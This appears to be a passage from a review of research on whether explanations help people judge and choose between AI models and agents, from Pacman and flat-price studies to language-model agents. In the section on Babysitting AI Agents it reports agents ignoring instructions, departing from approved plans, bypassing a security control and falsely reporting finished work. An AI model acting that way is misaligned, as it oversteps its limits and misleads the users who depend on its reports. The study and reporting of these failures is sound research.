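Pacman is a favourable case for Huber and colleagues' claim. Experienced players know that blue ghosts are worth a lot, so the highest-scoring agent would look sensible to them. Even if Pacman experts chose well in such an experiment, the result might not carry over to intensive care, or to any domain where the best agent does something professionals have learned to avoid.

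Sivaraman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI recommendations, whether good or bad, while novices relied too much on incorrect ones. These were mostly studies of diagnosis, where researchers can establish the right answer. The experiments didn't involve choosing between agents, but they suggest that experts and novices may make different mistakes. The two groups could therefore make a similar number of right choices but get the others wrong for very different reasons.

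Huber and colleagues' explanation therefore remains a plausible hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to vary both the explanation people receive and their knowledge of the domain, then measure which agent they choose. It would be better to give randomly selected participants a short lesson on what earns points over a whole game of Pacman than to recruit experienced players, who may differ from novices in other ways.

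## The same gap in prediction models and decision aids

A prediction model takes the facts of one case, such as a flat's size and number of bathrooms, and returns one answer. The user only has to decide whether to follow that answer, or which of two models to use. They don't have to work out how a habit, such as avoiding ghosts, affects the result of a whole game. If that calculation were the only obstacle to choosing well, people who understand a prediction model should have little trouble using it.

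### Knowing what a model will predict

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated what flats in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. They had the help of a linear model, which adds a fixed amount to the price for each unit of each feature. One version used two features:

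$$\text{price} = c + 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet},$$

where c is a constant. The other version kept these numbers and added six more features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the numbers inside the model (a "clear" model) and others saw only its predictions (a "black box"). Everyone saw all eight facts about every flat, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all of them. The groups therefore differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

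In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Another group worked without a model. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at it, e the participant's own estimate and a the actual price, the researchers measured three things:

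- The simulation error |m − g| is small when a person knows what the model will predict.
- The deviation |m − e| is small when a person follows the model.
- The prediction error |a − e| is small when a person estimates the price well.

On the ten ordinary flats, people with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions better than the other groups (p < 0.001). But they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5), and their own estimates were no better. All four groups with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model itself, so on average they would have done better by copying its answer.

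People with the clear two-feature model also said they were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, but they didn't act on that confidence. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same main results but not the difference in confidence.

A small deviation can mean that a person followed the model or that they already agreed with it. In the third experiment, with 1,000 people, the researchers therefore asked for one estimate $e_1$ before participants knew about the model and another, $e_2$, after they saw its prediction. They then calculated the "weight of advice",

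$$\frac{|e_2 - e_1|}{|m - e_1|}.$$

Someone who first says \$900,000, sees a prediction of \$1.3 million and settles on \$1.1 million has a weight of 0.5, because she moved halfway to the prediction. The weights again did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box (p = 0.205).

### Missing a mistake in a clear model

The last flat in the first two experiments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers invented it because the model adds \$350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued the two extra bathrooms at \$700,000. People shown a clear model could see the figure that caused the error, yet they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people shown a black box did (p = 0.003 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second).

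The invented flat had no true price, but the twelve flats also included a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model estimated the real flat's price less accurately than people without one, and those with a clear model were less accurate than those with a black box.

In the third experiment, people with clear models were no longer at a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes of the earlier disadvantage. The numbers in a clear model may distract people from the flat itself. People who have just guessed the model's prediction may also stay close to that guess. Those with a clear model guess the prediction well, so when the model overprices a flat, they start too high.

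In their fourth experiment, with 800 people, the researchers dropped the guessing and showed half the participants a message in red saying the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with a clear model again corrected the predictions for the two odd flats less than people with a black box did (p < 0.001 for both). With the message, this difference was no longer significant (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101), and people overall corrected the predictions more. This fits the idea that the numbers distract people. But the message nearly gave away the answer, and the clear model may still have had a smaller disadvantage for the second flat.

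Clear numbers did help the people who knew what to look for. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write that they designed the odd flats by using the model's numbers to find where it would go wrong. Participants had the same numbers, but \$350,000 per bathroom gives a reasonable price for most flats. Only someone who thinks about what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom flat will object to that figure.

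One of the researchers' suggestions was to have people make their own prediction before they see the model's. Researchers still haven't settled whether this helps. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) lists some studies that show the AI's suggestion immediately and others that ask people for their own decision first, and says it is not entirely clear how the order affects people's decisions.

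### Comprehension without more trust

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, measured understanding and trust separately. They told 199 participants that a university used an algorithm to decide on master's applications. A control group saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considers. The other four groups could study its decisions on individual applicants. Two of these groups could change an applicant's test scores or grades and see how the decision changed, and two saw a bar chart of how much each fact contributed to the decision. Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of two improvements would help an applicant more, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

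The control group averaged 4.63 correct answers and a trust rating of 4.46. The table shows how much each of the other groups differed from these averages.

| What people saw | Correct answers, out of 12 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Changeable applicants and bar chart | +2.87 | +0.05 |
| Changeable applicants | +2.31 | +0.24 |
| Fixed applicants and bar chart | +1.34 | +0.24 |
| Fixed applicants | +0.55 | +0.02 |

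Cheng and colleagues write that all four versions improved understanding significantly, but their regression table marks only the first three as significant. None of the differences in trust was significant, though with groups of about 40 people, the study could have missed an increase of half a point.

Some participants explained why they remained wary. One was uneasy about a machine making the final decision, and another thought an algorithm couldn't allow for exceptional cases. Learning how much weight the algorithm gives to a test score doesn't address either objection.

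This is weaker evidence of a gap than the flat-price experiments, because participants did not have to decide anything with the algorithm's help. Even those who came to understand the algorithm perfectly may have been right not to trust it more. It learned from 100 invented applicants whom two of the researchers had sorted into accepted and rejected, so there was no record of how the applicants did as students.

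### Tasks people know more or less about

If people need domain expertise to benefit from an explanation, explanations should work better on subjects they know something about. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the subject of the first task.

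Each participant worked through 32 cases, making a prediction, seeing the model's prediction and then making a final one. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw one of four kinds:

- Feature importance ranks the facts by how much the model relies on them in general.
- Feature contribution gives the amount by which each fact pushed this particular prediction up or down.
- Nearest neighbours are similar past cases.
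- Counterfactuals are changes to the case that would have reversed the prediction.

Wang and Yin wanted explanations to improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when it is uncertain, and calibrate their trust in it. In *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a longer account with three experiments, they conclude that many explanations achieved none of these aims on the task that people knew little about. On the more familiar task, feature contribution explanations achieved more of these aims than the other kinds did, even when the model was complex.

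This agrees with what Huber and colleagues suspected about Pacman. But the experiments compare two tasks rather than experts and novices on the same task, and reoffending differs from forestry in many ways besides familiarity. The participants' knowledge was also self-reported. Most people have opinions about crime, but that is much less than the expertise of an intensive-care clinician.

Other research from the same year found little benefit from explaining single predictions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that people made more accurate decisions when they had an AI's prediction, but it found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation improved accuracy further. People could tell to some extent when the AI was right, with or without the explanation. The AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of theirs, so starting with the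 better model is valuable.

### Picking the better of two classifiers

Explanations have helped people find the better model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. LIME makes many altered copies of the item, for instance by removing words from a text, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates the classifier's output for texts close to the original. The words with the largest weights are the explanation.

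The researchers tested LIME on two classifiers that sorted online discussion posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The original posts contained misleading clues, such as authors' names and parts of the message header, that predicted the right category only in this collection. The researchers had removed many of these clues from the second classifier's training posts.

| Classifier | Accuracy on posts from the same collection | Accuracy on new websites |
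|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The usual test score favored the worse classifier. Online workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw up to six posts, with up to six important words for each classifier side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The study tested four combinations of explanation and method of selecting posts, with 100 people for each. The workers were good at picking the better classifier in all four, and LIME's explanations helped them more than those of a simpler method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes.

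As in the Pacman studies, the choice of examples mattered. The researchers' selection method gives each word j an importance based on its weights $W_{ij}$ across the explanations of all posts i, and looks for the set of posts V that covers the most important words:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,]\; I_j.$$

The second formula counts each word once, however many of the chosen posts contain it. Suppose one word has a weight of 1 in nine explanations, another in four and a third in only one. Their importances are then 3, 2 and 1. A post explained by the first two words covers 5. A second post explained by the same two words would add nothing, so the program picks one explained by the third word, which adds 1. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids near-identical clips for the same reason. People who saw posts selected this way chose the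 better classifier much more often than people who saw random posts.

Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have chosen correctly without one. *Grad-CAM* (2016) comes closer to answering that with a test of image classifiers. In the test, 54 online workers compared two neural networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, that had named the same object in a picture. The workers saw a visual explanation marking what each network had responded to, then rated which network was more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). Because both networks gave the same answer and the researchers varied the order of the networks, workers who ignored the explanations should have averaged about zero. The average was 1.00 with an older kind of explanation and 1.27 with the paper's new one.

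The new images also made it easier to see which object a network was responding to. *Grad-CAM* reports that workers correctly named the category an image explained 61% of the time, substantially more often than with the older kind. Unlike in the 2023 Pacman study, the explanations that people understood better also helped them judge reliability better. But the workers compared only one pair of networks. They may have preferred whichever image outlined the object more neatly, and in other pairs the neater outline might come from the less accurate network.

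### Faults that people can recognise

Participants in the LIME experiment only had to notice that one of the two classifiers relied on names and headers, which anyone with a basic knowledge of religion can tell have nothing to do with faith or atheism. They didn't have to work out how a classifier would perform on thousands of websites. Other workers could improve the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds of about four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on new websites.

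The researchers had relied on the same ability when they simulated users. They added ten meaningless features to the data and assumed that simulated users would recognise and distrust any that appeared in an explanation. The simulated users chose well between classifiers, but the simulation did not test whether real people would recognise a less obvious fault.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training pictures stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to call any animal on a snowy background a wolf. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. They saw the predictions first without explanations, then with explanations that marked the parts of the picture relevant to each prediction.

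| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow as a clue the classifier might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

Here better understanding led directly to better-calibrated trust, and trust fell, as Miller argues it should when the model is poor. The study had no comparison group, so some students may have changed their minds only because the researchers asked the same questions twice. The students were also trained to see why snow is a bad clue.

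The defective Space Invaders agent, whose input never included its own ship, also had a fault of this kind. The 2023 Pacman agents did not, since avoiding ghosts is a mistake only for someone who wants points. The flat-price model is in between, because its fault is visible in the numbers but harmful only for unusual flats.

### Telling people where a model fails

Developers who know where a model does badly can also just tell people. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) calls such a statement a "behaviour description". An example is "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", which gives no reason for the failures.

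They tested these descriptions with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and naming birds. A third of the participants had no AI, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third also saw a description whenever a case belonged to one of two weak groups. The researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance:

| Cases | Number | AI's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
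| Ordinary cases | 20 | 19 |
| First weak group | 5 | 2 |
| Second weak group | 5 | 1 |

Participants with the AI heard that it was 90% accurate overall, although it was right in only 22 of the 30 cases, or 73%.

The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI at all, because they accepted its mistakes. People did significantly better with the descriptions than with the AI's answers alone. The warning was enough because people could tell the two woodpeckers apart once they stopped relying on the AI. Across all the birds, people with descriptions were more accurate than either the AI or people working without it.

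The overall results are weaker. People who had the AI and descriptions were significantly more accurate than people with no AI on reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points) and on birds (by 0 to 16). They were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI without descriptions. Descriptions made no difference on the satellite task, where people were already right about 90% of the time on their own. They also didn't change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they rated it, even where they changed how people used its answers.

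Unlike most of the explanations above, a behaviour description comes from checking the model's answers on many other cases, so even Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner can learn something new from it. It also states the result directly, so nobody has to infer it from how the model works. But developers can write one only for failures they have already found.

Even telling people the results directly doesn't always lead them to the right decision. Each hotel review is either genuine or fake, so whenever the AI is wrong, the opposite answer is right. Someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the ten with a warning would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading any of them. But the warnings didn't significantly improve participants' answers on those ten reviews, and participants who saw the warnings still did worse overall than if they had accepted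 all the AI's answers. Cabrera and colleagues think people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to overrule it.

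## Choosing among language-model agents

A language-model agent takes a request in ordinary words, writes a plan and carries it out by calling other software, for instance to search for flights or edit a file. Someone who wants an agent to book a holiday can choose from several, and nearly all of them will accept the job. She faces the same kind of choice as the owner of the two robot vacuum cleaners, but has less information to help her decide.

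Pacman has a scoring rule, but nobody has written one for "plan me a week in Japan", and the traveller may not realise she cares about short train rides until she sees a plan full of long ones. She has also seen very little of the agent's work. A Pacman agent only plays Pacman, so even a badly chosen clip shows it doing the relevant task. Someone who has watched a language-model agent correct three emails still has to guess how it handles a credit card.

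The explanations also come from different sources. Researchers calculate a saliency map from the agent's network, and Admoni and colleagues had a separate language model summarise records of an agent's games. A language-model agent usually writes its own plan beforehand and report afterwards. Both come from the same model that does the task, and they can be well written but wrong about what the agent will do or has done.

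### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that a model's usefulness depends on which questions people give it. If h(x|f) is the share of a person's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's performance in her hands is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x)).$$

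A more capable model can do worse by this measure. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user recognises the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic problems. She concludes that the second can do any mathematics and gives it equal numbers of problems in all three subjects. The first model gets everything right, while the second gets only two-thirds right.

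For every right answer she gets from the weaker model, she gets two right answers and a wrong one from the stronger model. She would have been better off with the weaker model only if a wrong answer does her more harm than a right one does her good.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements to study how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. They didn't revise it for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. BERT predicted that they would do so after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

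They then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight models. If b is the estimated belief that a model will answer correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b).$$

The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. A value of 1 represents someone who would use a model she thinks is more than 50% likely to be right, and a value of 99 represents someone who wants to be 99% sure. The table gives the average scores of four of the models, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

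| Model | User wants 50% certainty | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest at 50% and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the work people choose to give them, because people become overconfident in them.

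These numbers are weak support for that conclusion. At 99%, all eight models scored within 0.013 of each other, and each score came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score at that level also depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and it is scaled so that getting fewer wrong doesn't raise it. A cautious user might therefore still see fewer mistakes with GPT-4 than with Alpaca. Nobody in the study decided whether to use a model. The models are also several generations old, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

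The individual cases are more persuasive. Llama-2 correctly tracked one football player through a series of position changes, then failed on an almost identical question about another player. People who saw the first answer became more confident that it would get the second right, which would have been reasonable with a human. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which people judged a language model by what humans find difficult, which is a poor guide to where the model fails.

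### One opinion of the agent for every task

People also tend to expect an agent that is good at one thing to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had little functional specificity.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people do a series of tasks with a simulated assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on planning a day trip and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of a task's ten rounds, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

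Their opinions carried over. Participants who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Within a task, their estimates moved in the right direction but too slowly. The researchers compared each change with the one that Bayes' rule prescribes,

$$\Delta b = \frac{f - m}{n_0 + t},$$

where f is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the estimate so far, and t is the number of answers seen. The number $n_0$ measures how firmly a person holds her initial opinion, and the researchers worked it out by asking people in advance how much one right or wrong answer would change their minds. Someone who starts at 60% with an $n_0$ of 9 should move up by 0.4/10, or 4 points, after one right answer. Participants moved about half as far as the formula required.

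Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational. This seems too strict for real agents, since a system that is bad at grammar may well be bad at planning too, and a user who knows nothing else about it could sensibly take that into account. The participants' slow updating is more worrying, because they saw the correct answer every time and users of real agents often don't.

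Participants also acted on these estimates, letting the assistant answer more often when they thought it was accurate and less often when they were confident in themselves. A user who assumes that an agent good at emails is also good at bank transfers may therefore let it handle both. But participants chose between using one assistant and doing the work themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how people would choose between two assistants with different strengths.

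### Reading an agent's plan

If an agent writes a plan, its user can inspect it before the agent acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether this helps people judge an agent. Their 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, some could do both, and the rest could only watch. All participants reported whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome.

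The researchers counted participants' trust as calibrated if they trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. All four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51 on this measure. Three of the agent's six original plans had the top rating, so someone who trusted all six would also have scored 0.50.

A good plan can still lead to a poor outcome, so the next table compares trust with the agent's actual results. It covers the 63 people who could only watch. The trust figures are calculated from the published calibration scores.

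| Task | Quality of the plan, out of 5 | People who trusted the plan | Runs with the correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight booking | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

The calibration measure understated how well calibrated people were when they trusted the credit card plan, which was imperfect but usually worked. It overstated calibration for those who trusted the trip plan. That plan itself was fine, but when the agent carried it out, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The main finding still holds when the measure is changed. Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while success rates ranged from near zero to near 100%.

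Some of these failures would have been hard to predict from the plan. Across the study, the agent got the wrong result about a third of the time even when the plan had the top rating. Similarly, two Pacman agents can have the same strategy but different skill. The currency plan, however, had a visible defect that few people noticed. It put two trades into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step.

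Letting people intervene had mixed effects. Those who could edit plans often made good ones worse, and average plan quality fell slightly. Editing did let a few participants, 10% to 13%, get the correct result on the currency task. Participants who could correct the agent's actions but not its plan got the trip task right 23% of the time. Neither kind of control significantly changed how well people's trust was calibrated, and both made the work more demanding. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust in its results was slightly less calibrated (a correlation of −0.20).

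GPT-3.5-turbo was already old in 2025, and current agents fail much less often on tasks like these. A more capable agent may also write more convincing plans for the tasks it still fails. The study doesn't show whether people would have picked the better of two agents from their plans, since someone who trusts both too much may still rank them correctly.

### When people hand work over

Many people turn to an agent out of habit, before comparing agents. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants could use a chatbot for simple tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist. They used it more often than a separate group's stated preferences predicted. People also overestimated how much AI helped with such tasks.

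In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) logged what 73 undergraduates did while managing a website's users and posts. Fifty had an AI assistant that could do the same things as the buttons and forms, and the researchers told 25 of these to rely on it as much as possible. Students sent the assistant slightly more messages per task for deleting something (0.39 on average) than for updating something (0.25). The researchers had expected people to use it less for risky operations, but the differences between operations could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

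Differences between students mattered far more, accounting for about half the variation in messages. Some students rarely used the assistant even when told to rely on it. Students with these instructions made far fewer clicks per task than those without an assistant (5.7 versus 10.0), but they didn't finish significantly faster.

Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, partly because counting messages can't distinguish careful from careless use. The students also had no information about how reliable the assistant was at each operation, so they had little except habit to guide them. The study doesn't show whether such information would have changed what they handed over.

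### Failures that users miss or forget

People who have used an agent for months might be expected to know its weaknesses. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, give some reasons for doubt. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. It found 6,623 such failures, which they sorted into 23 categories. Among the most common were:

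- running on without making progress (15.4%)
- ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%)
- departing from the expected course, such as an approved plan (11.5%)
- reporting actions the agent had not taken (10.3%).

In one case, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found one unchanged. The last two categories are a problem for anyone who judges agents by what they write. A user can assess a plan correctly, but the agent may not follow it, and its report may hide the difference.

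Reddit users tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences, so these percentages don't show how often agents fail. To learn more about that, the researchers surveyed 73 people who regularly used agents. Each read about five kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced them, and rated how serious and how noticeable each one was. People tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61 across the 23 categories). They rated bypassing a security control 4.24 out of 5 for seriousness. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, though, and people may assume that a failure they can't see is serious.

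Before reading any scenarios, participants had to recall a time when an agent let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. How often people recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many had experienced it. Someone who chooses between two agents by recalling how they behaved may therefore be comparing a few memorable incidents.

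Participants who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to deal with it. But the study recruited only people who still used agents often, so it excluded anyone who had stopped using them because of a bad failure.

Mittal and colleagues propose several remedies but didn't test any of them. These include a trial run that previews the whole job, a log organised by the user's goals, and screenshots as evidence of what the agent did.

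### Advice on which model suits which task

If people can't easily infer an agent's strengths, developers could tell them. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes a way to do this with data from Chatbot Arena, a platform on which people compare answers from two language models and say which is better. The system would work as follows:

1. It sorts past questions into 30 types by similarity of meaning.
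2. For each model m and type c, it calculates the share of comparisons that the model won, $w_{m,c}$. For each type, it also calculates the share of comparisons that ended in a tie, $d_c$.
3. When a user makes a request, the system shows which type it thinks the request belongs to, and the user can correct it.
4. It recommends the model with the highest $w_{m,c}$ for that type and says why.
5. If $d_c$ is above a set limit, it takes extra care, for example by asking a clarifying question or having a second model check the answer.

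Such a recommendation would show how well each model has done on similar requests, so users would not have to predict a model's results from its strategy, which is difficult. Gu tested part of the idea on existing data and found that adding the question types improved predictions of which model would win a comparison and of how difficult a question was. Nobody used the system, so it is unknown whether it would help people choose.

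The win rates are also an imperfect guide to choosing a model. If one model won 60 of its 100 comparisons on programming questions and another won 45 of its 100, the formula selects the first, even if it faced much weaker opponents. The votes record which answer people liked, and people can like a wrong answer without knowing it is wrong. The comparisons also involved single answers to single questions, so they provide little evidence of whether an agent can finish a 40-step job.

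Developers already publish descriptions of their models. A model card describes a model's purpose, test results and limitations, and a system card does the same for a whole product, usually with more on safety. Some developers also describe a model's intended character, for example as careful or frank. None of the experiments described here had people read such a document and then choose between models.

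The earlier evidence gives some idea of how much a description of an agent would help a user choose. A user who reads that an agent is careful is in much the same position as a Pacman participant who knows that an agent avoids ghosts. She still has to work out whether the agent will process her invoices correctly or ask her for confirmation 30 times. A table of success rates by kind of task would be more like the warnings about classifiers' weak spots that Cabrera and colleagues tested, which improved some decisions and left others unchanged.

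### Two scores for the same model

Even a published success rate can be hard to interpret. Suppose a testing organisation publishes two results for the same model on a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The model solves 60% of the puzzles with the organisation's standard setup and 90% with one that uses the developer's own context management, the software that controls what information stays available to the model during a long session.

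Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The standard setup is the same for every company's model, so 60% is the number to compare with a rival's score on that setup. The 90% score shows what the model can do with software designed for it. A buyer whose product includes that software might find 90% the better guide to performance on similar puzzles, but one who plans to connect the model to her own software can't count on either number. She is choosing the model together with everything around it, and the same model could be a much better or worse agent in a different setup.

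She must also decide what a score on puzzles implies about her own work. *Large Language Models* (2024) warns against relying on intuition for this, because people assume that a model with top marks in a chemistry exam can handle other chemistry tasks, as a person with those marks could. The paper cites models that answered multiple-choice questions correctly and then failed when the same options appeared in a different order. The order would hardly matter to a human candidate, so an exam score doesn't need to reflect its effect.

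## How to measure whether an explanation helps people choose

Most studies of explanations for agents ask participants to predict the agent's next move, name its goal or rate the explanation, but not to choose between agents. Readers have to assume that people who do well on these tests would also pick the right agent. The tests often give conflicting results, though, so they can't all be good substitutes for observing a choice.

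### Feeling sure and being right

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers and colleagues compared how well people felt they understood the agents with how often they were right. They trained a fourth Ms. Pacman agent in addition to the three that ate dots, hunted blue ghosts or stayed alive. This one lost half a point for every time step it survived, which favoured dying quickly.

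The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation, by picking the agent's goal from the list of four. The explanations were:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps
- a sentence naming the agent's next action
- a saliency map for that action.

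Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time. The two columns on confidence combine the published figures for "confident" and "very confident" answers.

| Explanation | Right answers | Confident answers | Confident answers that were right | Felt understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
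| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly about half as often with the sentence. The reward forecast ranked second for accuracy but last for how well people felt they understood it. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between a person's accuracy and how well they said they understood an explanation, or how easy they found it to identify the goal. Confidence in single answers was only weakly related to accuracy. With the next-action sentence, 21% of the "very confident" answers were right.

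The missing correlation is only weak evidence that there is no link. With four questions per explanation, luck accounts for much of a person's score and could easily hide a moderate link. The researchers say they would ask more questions per explanation if they ran the survey again. But the averages over 100 people are much steadier, and they also rank the explanations differently from the accuracy scores.

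Two of the explanations helped people less than even their accuracy scores suggest. With the forecast, people identified the dying agent 50.5% of the time, but only that agent ever expected negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. With the next-action sentence, people did well only on the surviving agent (46.5%), perhaps because they tended to answer "survive" whatever they saw. They averaged about 23% on the other goals. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents.

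People did better than guessing on all four goals only when they watched the video of the agent playing. The researchers had noticed that the agents sometimes made poor moves for their own goals, which may have made the task harder.

### A test can change how people use an explanation

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with the decision it stood in for. The decision was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

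In the stand-in test, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and made the decision themselves. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Deciding with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
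| Right answers when the AI went wrong, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Right answers when the AI went wrong, ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

Researchers who ran only the stand-in test would have concluded that the explanations worked equally well and that people liked the similar plates better. In the real task, the similar plates helped people reject bad advice (p = 0.01), but people preferred the ingredient list. The similar plates had an advantage only when the AI was wrong. Over all 24 plates, the two explanations led to about the same accuracy.

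Buçinca and colleagues think the tests differ because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can skip it when they only have to judge a plate. They also had 11 people think aloud while doing the real task, which makes the explanation harder to skip. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people did in the stand-in test.

Something similar may have happened in the 2023 Pacman study. Participants had a reason to study the counterfactuals when naming each agent's key object. When they later chose an agent, they had their own written descriptions in front of them and could ignore the images. The published results don't show how many ignored them.

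### Liked, trusted and useful

People may also rate an explanation highly when another would help them more. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, gave 231 people an explanation of how a simulated car drives on a highway. Each person saw the same policy described as a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text or a short program, and predicted the car's next moves in four clips before and after reading the explanation.

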